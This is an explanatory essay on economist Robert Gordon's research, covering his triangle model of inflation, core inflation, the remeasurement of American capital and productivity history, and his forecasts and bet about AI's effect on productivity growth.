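The coefficients on past inflation, the a's, must sum to 1 so that inflation stays constant when unemployment equals the NAIRU and there are no shocks. In a rough illustration with a single one-year lag, inflation starts at 2 percent and unemployment stays 1 point below the NAIRU. Inflation then goes to 2.6 percent, 3.2, 3.8, and keeps rising. With a coefficient of 0.6 instead of 1, it would rise by a total of 1.5 points and stop, which is the lasting trade-off Gordon had believed in around 1970.

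Gordon (1985), in *Understanding Inflation in the 1980s*, prefers to see the terms for past inflation as the effect of contracts and other slow-moving arrangements, while many economists read them as a measure of what people expect. A carmaker buys thousands of parts from suppliers who have suppliers of their own, so a rise in the price of steel can take years to pass through to car prices, even if everyone knows it is coming.

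The supply terms account for stagflation. When Gordon set them to zero and kept unemployment at its actual levels, the two peaks of inflation between 1973 and 1981 disappeared from the model's predictions. The same terms explained much of the fall in inflation after Paul Volcker, then head of the Federal Reserve, raised interest rates sharply. From early 1980 to early 1985, predicted inflation fell 7 percentage points with the supply terms and 3 without them. Volcker's policy was also responsible for part of the supply terms' effect, because high interest rates pushed up the dollar and made imports cheaper. In 1982, with inflation still falling, Gordon and Stephen King forecast that each point of lower inflation would mean losing 3 to 3.5 percent of a year's output. Some forecasters had predicted a loss of 10 percent, and the actual figure was about 3.5 to 4.5 percent.

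The late 1990s were harder for the model. Unemployment fell from about 7 percent in 1993 to just under 4 percent in 2000, yet inflation was no higher. Cheaper energy and imports and faster productivity growth helped. Without them, the model would have predicted a rise in inflation of 1.3 points between 1994 and 2001. But its predictions had begun to run too high by 1994–95, and in 1997 Gordon dropped his assumption that the NAIRU changed only with the makeup of the labor force. Using a method devised by Douglas Staiger, James Stock and Mark Watson, he let it drift a little each quarter:

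N(t) = N(t−1) + a small random change

Gordon had to limit how much the NAIRU could change, because a NAIRU that could jump freely would absorb every error in the inflation equation. In his 2008 estimates it stayed between 5.7 and 6.5 percent from 1962 to 1988, then fell to 5.3 percent in 1998 and 4.8 percent in 2004–06. Gordon acknowledged that this fall explained low inflation only "in a mechanical way". The NAIRU fell in his estimates because inflation was lower than the model had predicted, so the fall cannot explain low inflation unless it has an independent explanation, such as changes in the labor market.

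### Did Gordon invent core inflation?

Headline inflation covers everything consumers buy. Core inflation leaves out food and energy, whose prices are volatile. Some accounts credit Gordon with introducing the distinction in 1975, but his papers from that year support a weaker claim. In his article on supply shocks, he separated an underlying "hard-core" inflation from four temporary "bubbles", caused by food, oil, the end of price controls and the devaluation of the dollar. In his other 1975 paper, he calculated a price index without food and energy. He also removed the energy that firms used to make other products, which today's core measures leave in. But "core" in that paper is the name of an equation, and *Monetary Policy and the 1979 Supply Shock* (Gordon 1979) still uses the phrase "inflation net of food and energy".

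Gordon was one of several people who arrived at the idea of core inflation within a couple of years of each other. He cites a paper from earlier in 1975 in which Charles Schultze took the rise in energy prices out of an index that already omitted farming. *The Ghost of Arthur Burns*, a first-hand account from inside the Federal Reserve published in Financial Advisor, describes how Burns, the Fed's chairman, blamed high food prices in 1973 on the weather and ordered his staff to take food out of the CPI. The account calls the result the first version of core inflation.

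Gordon has a better claim to have shown why core inflation is useful. In the triangle model, a jump in oil prices raises headline inflation at once, but its lasting effect depends on how far it spreads to other prices. Paul Krugman told Wellisz that this work was "hugely important". He said the Federal Reserve was right to look at core inflation and hold steady when commodity prices drove up headline inflation in 2008 and 2011.

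### The New Keynesian alternative

From the late 1990s many economists preferred another equation, the New Keynesian Phillips curve:

p(t) = αE[p(t+1)] + b[U(t) − N(t)] + e(t)

Here E[p(t+1)] is the inflation people now expect in the next period. A firm that can change its prices only occasionally has to consider where costs and other prices are going, so inflation today depends on expected inflation. This gives the equation a foundation in how firms make decisions, which Gordon's long list of past inflation rates lacks. The equation also allows inflation to fall quickly if people believe that the government has changed its policy. Sargent showed in 1982 that four extreme inflations ended this way, and Gordon agrees that his own model is wrong for such cases. He thinks it is also wrong for Italy and Britain, which brought inflation down from over 20 percent in the mid-1970s to low single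 digits.

His own historical estimates give the other side some support. He found that the coefficients on past inflation in the United States summed to 0.4 before 1929, 0.6 from 1929 to 1953 and 1.0 from 1954 to 1980. People's adjustment to different kinds of monetary policy could explain such a large change in inertia more easily than contracts and supply chains alone.

Gordon argued, though, that his triangle model was much better for the United States since the 1950s, and he tested it against a version of the New Keynesian curve that John Roberts of the Federal Reserve had published in 2006. He estimated both equations on data up to 1997 and used them to predict inflation for the next ten years, feeding in each equation's own past predictions instead of actual inflation. The triangle model's average error was 0.29 percentage points. Roberts's equation overpredicted inflation by an average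 of 2.75 points and put it at nearly 8 percent by late 2007.

This result counted clearly against Roberts's equation, but less clearly against the theory behind it. Roberts had used four quarters of past inflation in place of expected inflation, held the NAIRU constant and left out supply shocks. Gordon argued that researchers who estimate the New Keynesian curve nearly always end up with a similar equation, because they have to infer expectations from the past. Even so, an equation with no direct measure of expectations cannot show whether expectations matter.

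Roberts had also found that the Phillips curve had become flatter, meaning that unemployment had less effect on inflation. Gordon's 2008 estimates showed no such change, and he attributed Roberts's result to leaving out supply shocks. After the financial crisis, unemployment soared but inflation fell only modestly. When unemployment dropped below 4 percent in 2018, inflation hardly rose. By then Gordon accepted that all three sides of the triangle had shifted: the curve appeared to have flattened, oil prices had less effect than before, and past inflation fed less strongly into current inflation.

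Olivier Blanchard had suggested in 2016 that people now expected inflation to stay near the Federal Reserve's 2 percent target. If so, low unemployment would raise inflation by a limited amount, as economists had thought in the early 1960s. Gordon left open whether this was right, because the NAIRU might instead have fallen again. Goutsmedt and Rubin point out that the model Gordon gave up after 1972 had allowed for a lasting trade-off when inflation was low.

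Gordon's 2018 assessment predates the inflation that began in 2021. That inflation followed both disrupted supply chains and heavy government stimulus, so the triangle model, which includes supply and demand, is a natural place to start in explaining it. Naming those causes afterwards doesn't test the model, since almost any economist could have done so. A better test would be to take the model as it stood before the pandemic and see whether it predicts how high inflation went and how fast it came down.

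## From a puzzle about capital to the history of American growth

Gordon's work on growth began with a summer job after his first year at MIT, when he had to study newly published data on American economic history. In early 2016 he described what he had found on the MIT Alumni Association's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, a podcast about his book of that name. Economic progress had sped up after 1920, but the country's capital, meaning its buildings and equipment, had grown very slowly from the 1920s to the 1950s. As a result, output per unit of capital had almost doubled, a rise unlike any before or since.

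Solow's growth theory, which Gordon was learning at MIT, gave no reason to expect this. In the theory, output and capital end up growing at the same rate, so the ratio between them stays constant. Suppose an economy invests 16 percent of its output each year, 5 percent of its capital wears out, and output grows 3 percent. If capital is worth twice a year's output, investment equals 8 percent of capital, which replaces the 5 percent that wears out and adds 3 percent. If a war cuts capital to 1.5 times output, the same investment equals almost 11 percent of capital, so capital at first grows nearly 6 percent a year, and it keeps outpacing output until it catches up. After a jump, the ratio of output to capital should therefore fall back to its earlier level.

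For equipment, it did. Output per unit of equipment rose sharply between 1936 and 1944 and was back at its 1929 level by 1966. For buildings, it did not. The ratio of output to buildings was 0.59 in 1929 and averaged 1.13 from 1960 to 1996. Gordon wrote his thesis on the measurement of investment to find out why. (He says he wrote it without any supervision and one day just put it on Solow's desk.)

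The puzzle also affects total factor productivity. Economists calculate its growth by subtracting the contributions of labor and capital from the growth of output:

growth in total factor productivity = growth in output − a × growth in hours − (1 − a) × growth in capital

Here a is labor's share of income, about 0.7. If output grows 3 percent, hours 1 percent and capital 3 percent, total factor productivity grows 3 − 0.7 − 0.9 = 1.4 percent. If statisticians miss all the new capital, they get 2.3 percent. So some of the measured productivity growth in the middle of the century might have come from capital that nobody had counted.

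### The missing factories

Gordon identified some of that capital in a 1969 paper, "$45 Billion of U.S. Private Investment Has Been Mislaid". During the Second World War the government paid for many factories that private companies ran. Ford, for example, made B-24 bombers in a government plant at Willow Run, Michigan. The statistics included the bombers in output and the workers' hours in labor input, but left the plant out of private capital because Ford did not own it. Ford therefore appeared to be making bombers with far less capital than it actually used.

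Gordon added up what the government had spent on such plants and equipment from 1940 to 1965 and subtracted the small part already in the official capital data. That left $45 billion in 1958 prices, more than three-fifths of it from 1940–45. According to an article from FEE, a free-market foundation, privately owned capital shrank by $6.9 billion during the four war years, while the government spent over $17 billion on manufacturing plants and equipment. The Bureau of Economic Analysis later began recording this government-funded capital as a separate category.

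The wartime plants could explain only the part of the jump that came in the 1940s. Gordon made three more corrections, which he set out in *Interpreting the "One Big Wave" in U.S. Long-Term Productivity Growth* (Gordon 2000):

- **Old buildings.** The official data assumed that buildings and machines disappeared at a fixed age, even in the Depression, when hardly anyone was replacing them. Gordon pointed out that the centers of Chicago and New York were not full of vacant lots in the 1930s. He scaled retirements to investment, so that if investment was at half its usual rate, firms scrapped half as much.
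- **Highways.** Freight moved from private railroads to public roads, which private capital did not include, so he added the roads.
- **Equipment.** A machine wears out faster than a building, so each dollar of it has to earn more per year to be worth buying. He therefore gave equipment more weight.

The first two corrections and the wartime plants turn a 7.4 percent fall in capital between 1930 and 1944 into a 28 percent rise, which helps explain how the United States produced so much during the war. With all the corrections, output per unit of capital rose only 9 percent between 1926 and 1953, instead of 65 percent. In 2000 Gordon concluded that the corrections eliminated the permanent jump. By 2016 he was more cautious, saying that remeasuring capital solved only about half the puzzle. He attributed the rest to a real surge in what the economy could produce from its labor and capital.

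### One big wave

Most economists were asking why productivity growth had slowed after about 1972. They had considered oil prices, regulation, low investment and falling test scores, but none of these explained the slowdown well. Oil, for instance, was almost back to its 1972 price by the early 1990s, and productivity growth had not recovered. Gordon (1999), in *U.S. Economic Growth Since 1870*, pointed out that growth had also been slow in the late nineteenth century. He suggested that slow growth might be normal, and that economists should instead be explaining the fast growth in between.

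His figures for total factor productivity cover private business outside farming and housing. The corrected column allows for workers' education as well as the changes to capital.

| Period | Growth with standard inputs (percent a year) | Growth with corrected inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1871–1891 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| 1891–1913 | 1.20 | 0.86 |
| 1913–1928 | 1.43 | 1.01 |
| 1928–1950 | 1.90 | 1.01 |
| 1950–1964 | 2.35 | 1.86 |
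| 1964–1972 | 2.07 | 1.69 |
| 1972–1979 | 1.12 | 1.04 |
| 1979–1988 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| 1988–1996 | 0.67 | 0.26 |

The shape of the wave depends a lot on the corrections. In the longer paper of 2000, corrected growth was almost steady from 1891 to 1972, at between 0.77 and 1.17 percent a year, which looks more like a plateau. Gordon later moved the peak back again, and on unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 360* he called growth between 1929 and 1948 by far the fastest on record. The slowdown after 1972 depends much less on the corrections, since it appears in every version.

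Gordon's main explanation was that several great inventions had arrived close together. He put them in four groups: electricity; the internal combustion engine; oil, chemicals, plastics and drugs; and communication and entertainment, from the telephone to television. They took decades to spread, so their effects on productivity peaked long after their invention. He also thought that limits on immigration from the 1920s to the 1960s, along with high tariffs, had made labor scarce and expensive and encouraged firms to use less of it. The evidence was mostly timing, which is a weakness because many other things also happened in America only between 1913 and 1972.

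In his 2016 book Gordon also argued that wartime production laid the foundations for growth after the war. The economic historian Alexander Field disagrees in *The Impact of World War II* (2017). He argues that learning to mass-produce bombers and ships was of little use in peacetime, because the war's mix of products and costs was unique. If Field is right, the high productivity of the late 1940s needs another explanation.

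### Computers and the great inventions

Gordon (2000), in *Does the "New Economy" Measure up to the Great Inventions*, argued against the common expectation at the end of the 1990s that computers and the internet would start another wave. Computing power had become vastly cheaper, but each person still had limited time and attention to use it. NBER's summary of the paper, *The New Economy in Historic Perspective*, gives an example from his own experience. His newer computer had 100 times the memory and 60 times the speed of his 1983 one, but he could not think or type any faster on it.

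He also thought much internet activity replaced or duplicated what people already did. A bookseller that built a website to keep customers from moving to Amazon might protect its own profits without adding much to the country's output. And some of what people did online at the office, such as trading shares, was leisure.

Gordon was too pessimistic at first. In 1999 he argued that productivity growth showed no sign of a lasting revival outside computer manufacturing. The boom then continued for several more years, and he came to accept that computers and the internet had caused a burst of growth from 1996 to 2004. American productivity growth then slowed, from over 2.8 percent a year in the decade to 2005 to about half that afterwards, according to Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020). Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist now at Stanford, is one of Gordon's main opponents but agrees with him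 about this slowdown.

### Headwinds

In 2012 Gordon published "Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?", a paper that brought him much more attention. He restated its forecast in a 2014 NBER paper. He expected the real disposable income per person of the bottom 99 percent of Americans to grow 0.2 percent a year for perhaps the next 25 to 40 years, compared with 2.0 percent in the century before 2007.

Gordon told Jay Elwes of the British magazine *Prospect* in 2014 that he assumed productivity would keep growing as it had over the previous 40 years, so his forecast did not require innovation to slow further. Most people would still gain little because of what he called headwinds. When the baby boomers retire, hours worked per person fall. If output per hour grows 1.2 percent a year and hours per person fall 0.4 percent, output per person grows only 0.8 percent. If the richest 1 percent take more than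 their share of that, there is less for everyone else. Government debt means higher taxes or smaller benefits, which further reduce disposable income. Workers' schooling is also rising more slowly than it used to, which slows productivity growth itself.

Much of the 0.2 percent forecast depends on demography, taxes and how income is distributed, though people often treat it as a forecast about technology. Someone could accept Gordon's view of computers and still reject the number, for example because they expect inequality to stop rising.

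### *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*

The historical half of the book came from Gordon's chance discovery, at a bed-and-breakfast in Michigan, of Otto Bettmann's *The Good Old Days: They Were Terrible!* Its photographs show the misery of slum life in the late nineteenth century. Wellisz reports that Gordon then spent four years working out how daily life had improved since that period. One research assistant spent long hours reading nineteenth-century railroad timetables.

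The book came out in January 2016 and has 762 pages. Gordon argues that the century after 1870 changed American life in ways that can happen only once. In 1870 a typical house was not connected to any outside network. By 1929 a city house had electricity, gas, a telephone, running water and a sewer. Infant mortality could fall from about 20 percent to nearly zero only once. Travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of a Boeing 707 and has not become faster since.

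Output per hour grew 2.82 percent a year in the half-century before 1970 and 1.62 percent a year from 1970 to 2014. Gordon put growth since 1970 at about 1.4 percent excluding the boom of the late 1990s, and he expected 1.2 percent in the future. At that rate, output per hour takes 58 years to double, compared with about 25 at the rate before 1970.

### What his critics expected

Even Gordon's opponents mostly accept his history. Andrew McAfee, who wrote *The Second Machine Age* with Brynjolfsson, told Wellisz that Gordon was "absolutely unimpeachable about the past". McAfee and Brynjolfsson think that computers will do for mental work what the steam engine did for physical work, and that most of this is still to come.

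Gordon replied that computers were not new. They were printing telephone bills in the 1960s and had replaced typewriters and library card catalogs by the mid-1990s. General Motors had installed its first industrial robot in 1961. Robots were still raising productivity in manufacturing, he told Elwes, but manufacturing had shrunk from 30 percent of American jobs to about 8 percent. Outside manufacturing, he had a hobby of asking whether a robot would soon replace each person he met. One Friday his list included doctors, receptionists, cooks, a barber, supermarket clerks and professors, and he could not find anyone whose job was at risk. He thought machines might replace about 15 percent of jobs over two or three decades, and said he had heard Brynjolfsson and McAfee suggest 67 percent.

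This is probably the most important disagreement between them. A walk around town is weak evidence on it because it shows only what machines could do in 2014. Gordon was also thinking mainly of robots, while later AI systems work with text and code, which receptionists and professors handle all day.

Elwes suggested that someone in 1900 could have dismissed electricity in the same way. Gordon answered that nobody sensible would have, because only 9 percent of American homes had it and the remaining uses were obvious. He believed that people can forecast inventions fairly well, and cited a *Ladies' Home Journal* article from 1900 that foresaw air conditioning. But the same article predicted that the letters C, X and Q would disappear from everyday use, so its successes don't show that readers at the time could have known which predictions to believe.

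Joel Mokyr, an economic historian and Gordon's colleague at Northwestern, argues from science instead of current products. He thinks recent science has been as exciting as ever, and new science can lead to inventions that nobody foresees. The steam engine, for example, became possible only after people discovered that they could create a vacuum. Gordon replied that advances such as replacement body parts would come very slowly. They may, but that doesn't determine how large their effects will be. Electricity, which Gordon counts among the great inventions, also spread slowly.

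### Did the statistics miss the growth?

Gordon had spent decades showing that official statistics miss improvements in products. Critics could therefore ask whether productivity growth had really slowed or whether the statistics had started to miss more of it. Search engines and smartphone maps, for example, are very useful but barely appear in GDP because people pay little or nothing for them.

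Missing growth explains the slowdown only if the statistics miss more than they used to. If they missed 1 point a year both before and after 1970, true growth fell from 3.82 to 2.62 percent, and the slowdown is still 1.2 points. To eliminate the slowdown, the error would have to be 1.2 points a year larger after 1970 than before. Gordon argued on the MIT podcast that the error had been larger in the earlier period, because GDP had left out most of the benefit of running water, sewers, streets without horse manure and the conquest of infectious disease. He thought these mattered more than the convenience of a smartphone.

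This is a strong answer about living standards but a weaker one about output per hour, because clean water and longer lives mostly benefit people at home. His own price research also partly weakens it. In 1999 he reported that official price indexes for equipment had overstated inflation by much less before 1947 than afterwards, and that those for clothing and housing might have understated it from 1930 to 1970. If so, real output grew more slowly in mid-century than the records show, and he conceded that this might explain some of the wave.

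The effect is probably too small to explain much of the slowdown. Housing is roughly a tenth of output, so an error of 1 point a year in rents changes total growth by about 0.1 points. Errors in equipment prices mostly cancel, as Gordon found in his book on durable goods. Correcting them lowered growth in total factor productivity by 0.19 points a year in 1947–73 and 0.09 in 1973–83, a difference of 0.1 points.

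### His forecasts and AI

Gordon is known as a pessimist about growth, but his forecasts have been too high as well as too low. Gordon (2010), in *Revisiting U.S. Productivity Growth over the Past Century*, predicted that output per hour would grow 1.7 percent a year in the whole economy from 2007 to 2027, and 2.05 percent in private business outside farming. By his later count, the business figure for the 2010s was only 1.1 percent.

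In 2016 he expected AI to contribute to the 1.2 percent growth he forecast, but not to raise growth above that rate. He accepted that robots, AI and partly self-driving cars were coming, but thought they would spread slowly through a huge economy in which most people worked as they had ten years before.

He later bet Brynjolfsson $400 on the question. McAfee quotes the terms in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity growth in private business outside farming averages more than 1.8 percent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Gordon puts growth in the 2010s at 1.1 percent, so it would have to rise by more than 60 percent for Brynjolfsson to win. Syverson (2026) puts labor productivity growth in that decade at about 1.5 percent, which would require a rise of only 20 percent.

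By March 2025 Brynjolfsson was ahead, according to Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025). Productivity had risen 2.7 percent in 2024. Gordon had not changed his mind about AI. "It's not going to be a revolution," he said, because he doubted it could automate a large enough share of tasks. He added that he would be happy to be wrong, since everyone wants more growth.

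Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, notes that official productivity was still growing at an annual rate of 1.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025. These figures are above Gordon's forecast of 1.2 percent, but the comparison slightly overstates the gap. His forecast was for the whole economy, and in 2010 he expected business productivity to grow about a third of a point faster. Even after adding that third of a point, growth of 2.7 percent is well above what he expected.

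It is much less clear that AI is the cause. Brynjolfsson argued in February 2026 that its effects had finally become visible in the data, while Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, told clients that they had not (Fortune, 2026). Productivity also rises when firms work their existing staff and machines harder. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a measure of total factor productivity that removes this effect. Luck reports in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that this measure grew only 0.07 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026. One year of such a measure can be misleading, and the bet depends on labor productivity anyway.

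Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), four economists at the Federal Reserve Board, reviewed the wider evidence, mostly in June 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, they find that AI has had a small effect on total productivity growth so far, and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Those causes could still include earlier kinds of AI. Daniel Rock, who works with Brynjolfsson, told McAfee that the current figures probably reflect the machine learning of the 2010s.

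Gordon could therefore lose the bet even if generative AI has had little to do with the result, or win it and still be wrong about AI if its main effects come after 2029. Carollo and colleagues think large and lasting effects are likely. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, but it already seems to be speeding up research, and Gordon's forecast left little room for a technology that speeds up invention. As examples, Carollo and colleagues cite AI coding tools and OpenAI's recent work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.
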